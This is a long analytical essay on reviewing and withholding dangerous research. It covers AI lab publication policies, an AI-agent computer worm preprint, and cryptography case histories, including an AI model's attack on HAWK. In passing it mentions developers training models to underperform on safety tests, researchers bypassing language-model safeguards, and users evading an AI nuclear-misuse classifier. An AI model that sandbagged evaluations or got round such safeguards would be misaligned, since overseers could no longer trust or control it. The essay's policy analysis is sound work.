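Officials met their 1 August deadline for the framework. The White House then declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Two days after that report, a leak revealed an important detail, a planned exemption for lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). In September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had read the rules, since open-source developers had mostly missed the preview.

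A government could reasonably withhold the benchmark's questions and perhaps its pass mark. The tasks might contain usable attacks, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them and so stay below the threshold. These risks don't justify withholding the procedure, the duties of companies, the protection for their secrets or the route for a complaint. Australia's signals agency makes this distinction with the software flaws it discovers.

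European law is closer to the Australian example. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act gives regulators published powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. A company can dispute whether a regulator has exceeded those powers. Under the American framework, a small developer may not be able to find out whether its model is covered. RUSI also doubts that the framework is meaningfully "voluntary" when the government has shown that it can order a company to cut off access.

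The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. One question Conner listed as unresolved was whether a company that joins may still share its model with other governments. Allied testers would need to know this before they could plan their own review.

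## Review by laboratories, universities and journals

Much defence-relevant AI research never reaches a government reviewer. A company that funds its own research has no contracting officer to ask, and a university group on a civilian grant can post a paper online as soon as it finishes writing. Such a paper gets a prepublication review only if the laboratory, university or journal chooses to conduct one.

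A laboratory can forbid its employees to publish and can change a project while experiments are still running. A university mostly advises, since academics expect to decide for themselves what to publish. A journal sees the work last, often after a preprint has gone online, and an author it rejects can try another journal.

### Early proposals for AI research

The dispute over GPT-2 showed that AI researchers had no agreed rules for risky papers. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, consulted researchers and published six recommendations in 2021. It asked authors to discuss possible harms in their papers. It asked research managers to look for harms early in a project and give credit to staff who found them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider harms when judging papers, and to set up a separate review for the riskiest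 ones.

The coalition also pointed out a practical obstacle to copying the way people report software flaws. Someone who finds a way to make convincing fake videos has no vendor to tell, and they reveal that the technique exists when they ask around for people who could help.

For teams that decide to wait, Partnership on AI listed several ways to time a release. The examples apply them to the drone detector.

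| Option | When the team publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Once it is satisfied that protections are in place | The missed drone type, after a repair |
| Staged release | In steps, watching how people use each one | A weak version of the model before the full one |
| Timed release | On a date announced in advance | The failed designs, next June |
| Evented release | When an outside event changes the balance | The training method, once a rival is about to publish it |
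| Periodic evaluation | No promised date, only a date for reconsidering | The weights, reconsidered every January |

A timed release commits the team most firmly, while periodic evaluation commits it to very little. A weakness of evented release is that if two laboratories are each waiting for the other to publish, a rumour that one is about to do so could lead both to publish.

Partnership on AI expected internal review to help organisations understand their risks, but it also expected problems. Researchers avoid a slow process, so low-risk papers need a quick route through review. Small laboratories can't afford the review boards that large ones can, and talented young researchers may prefer employers with no review at all.

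In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked to biology, computer security and nuclear technology for better publication policies. They recommended that AI laboratories set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards, with members from their safety and security teams, and complete a risk questionnaire before publishing a paper or sharing a model. Laboratories would store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. A time stamp lets researchers prove later that they had a result first, which removes one reason to publish quickly. The fission physicists had wanted the same protection in 1939. However, a repository also puts a laboratory's most dangerous results in one place, which makes it a target for theft.

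Those who favor caution argue mainly that a laboratory can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. They also cite the "unilateralist's curse": when any member of a group can act alone, the least cautious member tends to decide the outcome. Wasil and colleagues apply this idea to building dangerous AI systems, but it also applies to publishing papers. Suppose ten laboratories independently reach a dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If good review cuts each laboratory's chance of error to 2%, the chance of publication falls to 18%. But if only nine laboratories adopt the review and the tenth has a 50% chance of error, the chance of publication is 58%, only slightly below the original 65%.

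### What AI laboratories do now

In 2023 AI companies gave safety as a reason for publishing less. Wasil and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end.

By 2025 the reported reasons for withholding research were mainly commercial. That April the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind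 was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use and findings that made its Gemini models look bad. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 "transformers" paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules. Abildgaard's company sells AI tools for scientists, so it has a commercial interest in open papers.

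Meta made a similar change later that year. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, by Huang and Weinberg, cites two people who said that the company's FAIR laboratory, long known for open research, now needed an additional review before publishing its work. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company had not prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*. Both statements could be true, since a review can discourage researchers from submitting papers even if the reviewers never reject one.

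These accounts come mostly from unnamed employees, but broader evidence is consistent with them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on a study that found the industry was withholding key information, and The Information wrote in June 2026 that leading AI companies were cutting back the research they share. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024, found that the share of papers with an industry author declined. This doesn't prove that companies withheld papers, because academics may have submitted more. Since 2018, industry papers at these conferences have documented their experiments more fully than academic ones.

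A six-month embargo imposed for commercial reasons can also keep a method from a foreign army for that time. But the reviewers choose which papers to hold back based on their value to competitors, so a dangerous result with no commercial value could be published immediately.

### The 2026 adaptive-worm paper

Universities have less commercial reason for secrecy and usually have fewer procedures for maintaining it. In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto posted *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues), a preprint describing a worm that used AI to adapt to each target. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. The team built and tested their worm on an isolated network, and put the discussion of misuse before the paper's introduction.

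Before posting the paper, the authors asked several university offices for advice on how to disclose the result. They asked university officials to help protect the equipment. They also told several Canadian government bodies about the threat, and they say these conversations influenced how they contained the worm, reviewed the paper and planned access to the code. They invited other governments to contact them after publication.

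The team then removed parts of the method, details of the supporting software and experimental details that readers didn't need from the manuscript. Wright (2026) noted in *A Fundamentally New Threat* that the paper also didn't name the language model. The team says it considered whether other researchers could still understand the threat after each cut. Earlier in the project, it had avoided improvements that would have made the worm harder to detect, unless the demonstration needed them.

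The team promised to publicly release the test environment on publication, along with an account of how they had contained the worm. They would withhold the worm's code until the university had set up a process for vetting researchers, who would also have to sign usage agreements.

This is a good way to divide the project, because defenders can use the test environment to try out their own protections, while an attacker gains little from an empty network. But when the preprint appeared, the vetting process was still a plan and peer review was unfinished, so readers had to accept strong claims about the worm without being able to check the parts that mattered most. The statement describes what the authors withheld and why, but sets no date or condition for reconsidering that decision.

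The people the authors consulted could advise on the law, on containment and on whom to warn. Only the authors and perhaps a few specialists could judge which details would save an attacker a month of work, and the authors had an interest in publishing. The senior author, Nicolas Papernot, said in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* that it was well understood that similar efforts were under way behind closed doors. If so, capable attackers learned less from the paper than it appears, but outsiders can't check that either.

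### The 2025 paper on AI-designed proteins

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington faced a similar choice, but they had the unusual advantage of being able to name almost everyone who needed to act. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. In 2023, while preparing for a workshop, the three used AI to produce altered genetic codes for the poison ricin. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that they sent the sequences to four DNA companies and that nearly all the sequences passed the screening.

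Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the authors' paper to the workshop and advised them against distributing it, and they took the advice.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by Horvitz, reports that the team worked confidentially for 10 months with partners, including DNA companies and biosecurity organisations, to test and improve the screening software. The team delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use. *Science* published the study, with Wittmann as lead author, on 2 October 2025, two years after the workshop. The team had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the improved software still missed a small fraction of them.

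The researchers also had to decide how much of the method to publish. They consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper and put the sensitive data and code under controlled access with IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation.

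1. A researcher applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an employer and an intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
3. The researcher signs an agreement fitted to the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
4. IBBIS releases material from the appropriate tier. The tiers run from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software.

The scheme has rules for declassifying material as risks decline, and for handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. The project gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. Permanent funding matters because someone has to read applications and check identities long after the researchers have moved to other projects. A university that promises vetted access without a budget may end up with no one to answer requests.

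Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. It is a promising precedent for AI research, but the circumstances made it easier. The DNA companies were few enough to contact privately and could repair their software without needing millions of customers to act. The worm team had no short list of organisations to contact, because any organisation with a computer network might be a target. Most university groups also could not afford the endowment. Journals or funders could pay for a shared service so that each team need not create its own.

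### How well review works

Both teams put unusual effort into review, so their papers are weak evidence of ordinary practice. In *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2026), Happe and Cito examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced AI agents able to attack computer systems. They found 35 in a database of published research. The other 19 were available only as preprints, which they found by looking for papers that cited either of two early papers, one of them their own. They scored each paper on what it reported about ethics.

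| Reported in the paper | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Measures to protect the experiment and its immediate target | 91% |
| Dual use, meaning that others could misuse the work | 57% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| A concrete countermeasure | 15% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision to proceed | 7% |
| Source code released | 39% |
| Attack prompts printed, but full code not released | 11% |
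| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 7% |

Happe and Cito counted a stated decision to restrict code for security as a concrete countermeasure, so the 15% is fairly generous. Among papers that recognised dual use, nearly half reported no countermeasure, not even general advice. In 17% of the papers, researchers had bypassed a language model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer.

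The study records what authors wrote, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. For 43% of the papers, readers can't tell whether the authors deliberately withheld the code or never thought about it. Most of the agents used known attacks, and only one paper reported finding a new flaw, so releasing the code probably helped unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

Most of these papers predate the stricter rules that security conferences adopted for 2026. Six leading conferences now have ethics requirements and may reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security asks authors to list their countermeasures or the risks that remain. The worm paper follows that guidance and, unlike most of the 54 papers, has a separate ethics section, weighs harms and restricts access to its code. Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will be enough, because authors can satisfy most of the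 requirements by describing possible harms. They want conferences to ask directly about releasing code, reporting bypassed safeguards and helping defenders.

#### How often journals object

Biology journals have screened papers for longer, and they rarely stop one. The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the field's journals, began special checks after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2002 it received about 14,000 manuscripts. About 300 got an extra check because they concerned organisms on an official list of dangerous agents, and two of those went on to further review. In 2003 editors of leading journals agreed to sometimes change or refuse papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits.

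Few journals set up much of a system for reviewing research that could be misused. David Resnik and colleagues surveyed biomedical journals in 2011 and received replies from 155 editors. About 8% of these editors' journals had a written policy on such research, and about 6% had reviewed any in the previous five years.

Nobody can tell from such low totals alone whether dangerous papers are rare, editors fail to recognise them, or authors remove the dangerous parts before submitting. The microbiologists also had a list of organisms to search for, but an AI journal has no equivalent. A search for words such as "attack" would flag many papers on computer security and miss a general training method that could be used for missiles.

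#### The flu papers of 2011–12

The best-known attempt to redact a scientific paper failed. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka to *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

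The board had no power to compel the journals, though both took its advice seriously. The plan required a way to give the missing details to health officials and scientists who needed them, and nobody had one ready. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

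The board said it reversed its decision because the revised papers explained the risks more clearly and members had heard more about how the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Critics, including one board member, thought the information presented at the March meeting had favoured publication. Either way, the review came too late to work well, because the experiments were over, Fouchier had described the results at a conference in September, and months of headlines had drawn attention to the papers. The board also had no working route for controlled access, which the Wittmann team set up before publishing, so it had to choose between publishing details that worried it and withholding them from people who could use them.

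### When "security" is an excuse

All these systems rely on people giving honest reasons for withholding work, but a laboratory may have other motives. Partnership on AI warned that a company could protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an online forum for AI safety, suggests other possible motives. A laboratory may want to keep a useful technique to itself, avoid questions about why it doesn't use a safety method it considers too expensive, or avoid disclosing a problem it can't solve. It may also have a good reason for withholding the same work.

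A paper's content often helps to distinguish security concerns from commercial ones. A finding that Gemini scores below a rival on some test embarrasses Google but gives an attacker almost nothing, so security is a poor reason to hold it back. Research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models is harder to judge, because attackers might use it. But if security were the concern, DeepMind could tell OpenAI privately and publish after a fix, whereas shelving the paper would leave the weakness in place.

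Outsiders rarely see enough to make this judgement, so replies to the objection usually propose procedures. A laboratory can log its reason for each restriction, as Navaie's disclosure ladder requires, and state whether the reason is security, commerce or law. Companies are entitled to trade secrets, and a company loses little by writing "commercial". DeepMind's reported label, "strategic", is at least candid. A laboratory could still lie in the log, but it would have to commit to a reason that a later reviewer can test.

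That later reviewer should have no stake in the result. The boards proposed by Wasil and colleagues would draw on safety and security staff, who are independent of the product team but work for the same employer. Partnership on AI suggested a shared pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements. This pool would also help laboratories too small to have a board. Papernot has since proposed that universities act as a "transparency bridge" by examining new AI models for cybersecurity threats before release (Pinto, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*). Outside reviewers can judge only what the laboratory shows them, so they need to see a list of everything it has withheld.

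An expiry date on an embargo puts the work on whoever wants to keep the paper secret. Wasil and colleagues are right that a laboratory can always publish later, but somebody has to remember the paper, and its authors may have left. If an embargo ends automatically unless a reviewer gives a new reason to renew it, a forgotten paper gets published. Reviewers may, however, start renewing embargoes out of habit, as has happened with many American patent secrecy orders. For the few findings that will stay dangerous for decades, a date for reconsidering the embargo makes more sense than a date for release.

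Appeals let authors challenge a bad decision, provided that someone who wasn't involved in it hears them. An employee may still hesitate to accuse an employer of using security as an excuse. In November 2026 DeepMind staff in London were protesting against a contract clause that restricts criticism of the company. One told the Washington Post that the clause was meant to intimidate people (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026). Staff with older contracts want those changed too. Even an unenforceable clause can make an appeal feel risky, so a laboratory that wants honest appeals should exempt them from such clauses in writing.

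### A checklist for judging a review

1. Does the review start while the team can still change its experiments?
2. Can the reviewers stop or alter a paper, or only comment on it?
3. Does at least one reviewer know how an attacker would use the work, and does at least one gain nothing from its publication or suppression?
4. Is there a written reason for each restriction, with commercial reasons kept separate?
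5. Does each restriction lapse, or come up for reconsideration, on a fixed date?
6. Have the people who could repair the problem received enough detail to do it?
7. Can a qualified outsider obtain the withheld material, and who will pay for the vetting in five years' time?
8. Can an author appeal to someone who took no part in the decision, without risking a job?
9. Has the process ever cleared a paper that embarrassed the organisation?

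## Getting useful scrutiny from outsiders

A review board decides whether a paper would help an attacker. It rarely has time to find out whether the work is correct, so that job falls mostly to people who read the paper after publication. Supporters of staged openness count on those readers, but publishing something doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. For outsiders to improve the drone detector, for example, four things have to happen:

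1. The laboratory publishes enough to test. Readers can do nothing with a bare score of 94%, but they can do a lot with the test-range recordings and the scoring code.
2. Somebody able to test it also wants to. A specialist in acoustics might, if finding a flaw would make a good paper or win a prize.
3. The specialist knows whom to tell and doesn't risk a lawsuit by telling them.
4. Whoever controls the detector can repair it, and does.

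Outsiders help most with flaws that are hard to notice. Suppose one specialist in 200 would spot a particular flaw after a month's work. Five cleared reviewers would together have a 2.5% chance of finding it, and 300 outside specialists would have a 78% chance. The real advantage is smaller, because most readers never spend a month on a paper and specialists with the same training tend to miss the same things.

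Cryptography has the longest record for testing the claim. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the design, but since the 1970s governments and companies have published some ciphers in full, some in part and some not at all.

### DES: a public cipher with secret reasons

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974. The US government adopted it in 1977 and published every step of the algorithm, but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected that it contained a hidden trap door.

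Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally explained why IBM had kept DES's defences secret. Coppersmith had been on the IBM team, which knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis and built DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to explain the defences, because doing so would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

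In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the key into both messages identically, so the key cancels out of the difference between them. The data then pass through lookup tables called S-boxes, which are meant to scramble the difference but do so unevenly. For one input difference, the first S-box gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give 2. An attacker can chain such patterns through the cipher's 16 rounds and use them to recover the key.

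IBM's rules allowed no pattern to occur more than 8 times in 32, or one in four, and forced every chain through many S-boxes. Coppersmith puts the average at 1.6 or more per round, or about 19 S-boxes over 12 rounds. If the S-boxes behave independently, the chance that a whole chain holds is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion.

Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, began investigating the attack in 1988. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Their later attack on all 16 rounds is impractical because it needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

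IBM's secret therefore lasted about 16 years. Outsiders confirmed that the cipher was strong without reading the design notes, because the published algorithm gave them enough to test. The secrecy did hurt other designers. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and researchers broke versions of it with related methods in 1988 and 1990. The NSA may not have minded weak foreign ciphers, but American designers who didn't know the secret were just as exposed.

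The most serious weakness of DES was in the published part. Its key had only 56 bits, and in 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford warned that a purpose-built machine could try every key. The government renewed the standard several times anyway. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

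### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

The NSA kept its next cipher for public use, Skipjack, entirely secret. Skipjack ran inside the Clipper chip, which the government announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that two Clipper chips had to exchange an "access field" before they could communicate. The field contained a copy of the key for that conversation, encrypted with another key that the government held, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in.

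Few people would trust Skipjack, a secret cipher, on the NSA's word, so five cryptographers from outside the government evaluated its strength and published their conclusions in *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). One of the five, Walter Tuchman, had worked on the DES cipher at IBM. The reviewers saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking Skipjack.

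A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in Clipper without seeing the cipher, by experimenting with a prototype card that used the same system. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether an access field was genuine, so about one in every 65,536 random fields would pass. A user could keep generating fields until one passed, then hold a strongly encrypted conversation that investigators couldn't unlock. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the system still met its basic objective of giving users secure communications while allowing lawful wiretaps. That was a weak answer, because the users most determined to avoid wiretaps were the ones investigators would most want to hear.

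The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998, after much debate, according to Crypto Museum. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), dated the next day, reported an attack on 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds after several hours of work. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) describe their later attack on 31 rounds, which was only slightly faster than trying every key. After deleting 3 of the cipher's 320 simplest operations, they could break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer.

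The full cipher survived, so the five reviewers had been right. But a buyer in 1993 couldn't have learned from their report how thin the safety margin was. The reviewers couldn't have measured it either, because Biham and colleagues used a new technique to attack 31 rounds. Publishing a design lets outsiders keep testing it with methods that didn't exist when it was reviewed.

Public analysts also make mistakes. Another group had published attacks on up to 28 rounds of Skipjack, and in 2001 a reader found that some of them didn't work.

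### Dual_EC_DRBG: a known danger that stayed in use

In 2006 NIST published a standard for random number generators, the programs that supply unpredictable numbers for encryption keys. One of the four methods in it, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. The standard included two constants for the calculation but no explanation of where they came from.

Outsiders found the danger in about a year. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that related them. Anyone with that number could predict the generator's future output after seeing a short stretch of it. Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse anyone of doing this, and they couldn't have proved it without knowing how the NSA had picked the constants.

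NIST left Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard for six more years, and the security company RSA made it the default in a widely sold toolkit. In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, and NIST then advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. Two years later the network company Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Somebody had replaced one of the method's constants with their own, which let them exploit the weakness.

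The process worked until the flaw had to be repaired. The algorithm was public, and capable people tested it and announced the flaw at a leading conference. But they had no power over the standard, and the agency with the most influence over it apparently wanted the flaw to stay. A laboratory that invites scrutiny should therefore decide before publication who must answer a report and by what date.

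### TETRA: where secrecy did buy time

Police forces, armies, and railway and power grid operators in many countries use TETRA, a European radio standard from 1995. Its encryption algorithms were secret, and manufacturers could see them only under confidentiality agreements.

In 2021 researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security company, extracted the TETRA ciphers from a Motorola radio. One of them, TEA1, nominally had an 80-bit key, but a step in the cipher shrank it to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Midnight Blue told the Dutch authorities in December 2021 and waited until July 2023 to publish, so that operators could prepare. That November the European standards body responsible for TETRA decided to publish its ciphers.

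Secrecy protected TEA1 for a time. Any cryptographer who had seen the design would have noticed the 32-bit key at once, yet nobody published an attack for 28 years, and criminals with radio scanners probably couldn't listen in. It's much less clear that secrecy kept out intelligence agencies, which could have taken a radio apart as Midnight Blue did and wouldn't have announced it.

The weakness of keeping the cipher secret is that radios stay in service for decades. Suppose the chance that some hostile group extracts the cipher is only 5% a year. By the twenty-eighth year, the chance that it has been extracted is about 75%. By then the flaw is in a great many radios, and their owners have to change ciphers or add another layer of encryption. If the designers had published TEA1 in 1995, critics would have exposed the flaw within weeks, when very few of the radios existed.

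The sixteen-year secret about DES was different, because the cipher was sound and the secret was a method of attack. An AI laboratory that withholds a method for finding flaws resembles IBM, but one that withholds the design of a safeguard nobody else has tested could be in the position of TEA1's designers without knowing it.

### SIKE: eleven years in the open

NIST now chooses ciphers through open competitions and asks people to attack the entries. Its current competitions are for methods that could withstand quantum computers. In its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, NIST encouraged readers to look for errors in the specifications and security proofs, and said that earlier attacks had led to corrections in designs that later became standards.

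SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, based on an idea that had been public since 2011. NIST advanced it to a fourth round of analysis in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on one processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure.

The competition worked as intended, since the flaw was found when almost nobody depended on SIKE yet. But finding it took eleven years, even though the design was fully published, prizes were on offer and many capable people were looking. Castryck and Decru used a 1997 theorem from a branch of geometry that few cryptographers knew. A lack of published attacks is therefore more reassuring when the people who have tried to find one have a wide range of expertise. A defence laboratory that publishes its method at a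 single specialist conference may get hundreds of readers who all know the same mathematics.

### HAWK and scrutiny by machine

An AI model can bring knowledge from several fields to the same problem, and by 2026 models were finding flaws that specialists had missed. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack on HAWK, an open candidate in NIST's competition for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

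HAWK hides a secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. To forge signatures, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that this would be far easier for anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the grid, a way of moving it that leaves it looking the same. They judged HAWK safe because nobody knew such a symmetry. Mythos Preview found one, which let the attacker search for short paths in a lattice of about half the original dimension.

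| Version | Estimated cost of an attack before | After | Fall in the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 37% |

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) gives the figures for the two larger versions in basic computer operations. Anthropic described the effect as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is roughly true of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve, but the estimated security fell by less than half. An attack on HAWK-512 now takes about four trillion times fewer operations and is still impossible in practice. The practice version can be broken in an expected time of about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026).

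Anthropic warned HAWK's designers in June, and they withdrew it from the competition the day after the announcement. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its parameters, but its main attraction was its small size and speed. HAWK's designers took weeks to act on the warning they received, while the owners of Dual_EC_DRBG took six years to act on theirs. Part of the reason is that a designer loses little by admitting defeat in a competition.

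#### How much of the work was the machine's

The person supervising the model was not a lattice specialist and gave mostly organisational advice. One AI agent dismissed the crucial idea as unworkable, and a second agent pursued it and persuaded the first. But the model began by thoroughly reading the published literature, and most of the ideas it used were already known. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human reached similar results later that week.

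Machine scrutiny therefore still depended on public human scrutiny. Van Gent and Pulles had described an approach that could lead to an attack but believed nobody could make it work, and about a year later a machine did. That is a good outcome in a competition, but if HAWK had been protecting a payment system, their 2025 paper would have looked like a hazard.

#### False alarms and the cost of checking

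A month before Anthropic's announcement, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) posted a more severe attack on HAWK. If it had worked, longer keys would have given little protection. The argument relied on four unproven assumptions, which the researchers said they hadn't tested.

*On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes a 48-hour attempt to build the attack with the help of two AI models. A crucial step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 trials on a version twice that size. Saarinen traced the failure to the fourth assumption, and Nelson and colleagues corrected their paper ten days after posting it. AI helped expose a false alarm that might otherwise have led NIST to reject HAWK.

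An attack is harder to check when nobody can run it. Alongside its HAWK result, Anthropic published a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. The model devised the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. A laboratory that publishes a safeguard in 2026 may get hundreds of machine-written reports of flaws, many of them wrong, and will need people to sort them. It can reduce the work by accepting only reports that include a working demonstration.

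Models can also examine designs that no specialist has thought worth studying. CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July 2026, includes published ciphers that had received limited attention. According to the abstract quoted in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), models found an apparently unknown way to recover keys from the cipher SpoC and an error in the published security proof of the scheme KINDI. Five models each broke 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder of the benchmark's two tiers.

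This eases the shortage of willing experts, but only for people who can use a capable model. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview when the model was used to attack HAWK, and most university groups can't afford the $100,000 cost. Saarinen argues that cryptographers need powerful open models for this reason. A publisher could also pay for the machine time and let an outsider direct the search.

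### An AI safeguard with a secret core

Applying this to AI safeguards is difficult because the test material may itself be dangerous. In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It was meant to flag conversations in which somebody seemed to be trying to develop a nuclear weapon, but allow questions about nuclear power stations, nuclear medicine and arms control.

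The agency drew up a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier and write several hundred artificial test prompts. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. The list, the prompts and the classifier stayed private.

| Question | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|
| Is the general approach sensible? | Judge it from the published description |
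| Is the 94.8% figure right? | Nothing without the test prompts |
| Do the warning signs cover the real dangers? | Nothing without the list, and probably a clearance |
| How often does it flag harmless questions? | Very little, since users may never learn that it flagged them |
| Can a determined user get round it? | Try, and look exactly like the people it is meant to catch |

Even if the scores are correct, they don't justify much confidence in the classifier. Suppose 150 of the test prompts were harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them, so the test can't rule out a rate that high. At that rate, 100,000 harmless questions from students and engineers would produce 2,000 false alarms. The detection score is also limited, because the people who wrote the harmful prompts weren't trying to get past the classifier. Published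 tests have generally found that most AI defences fail against attackers who study them and adapt.

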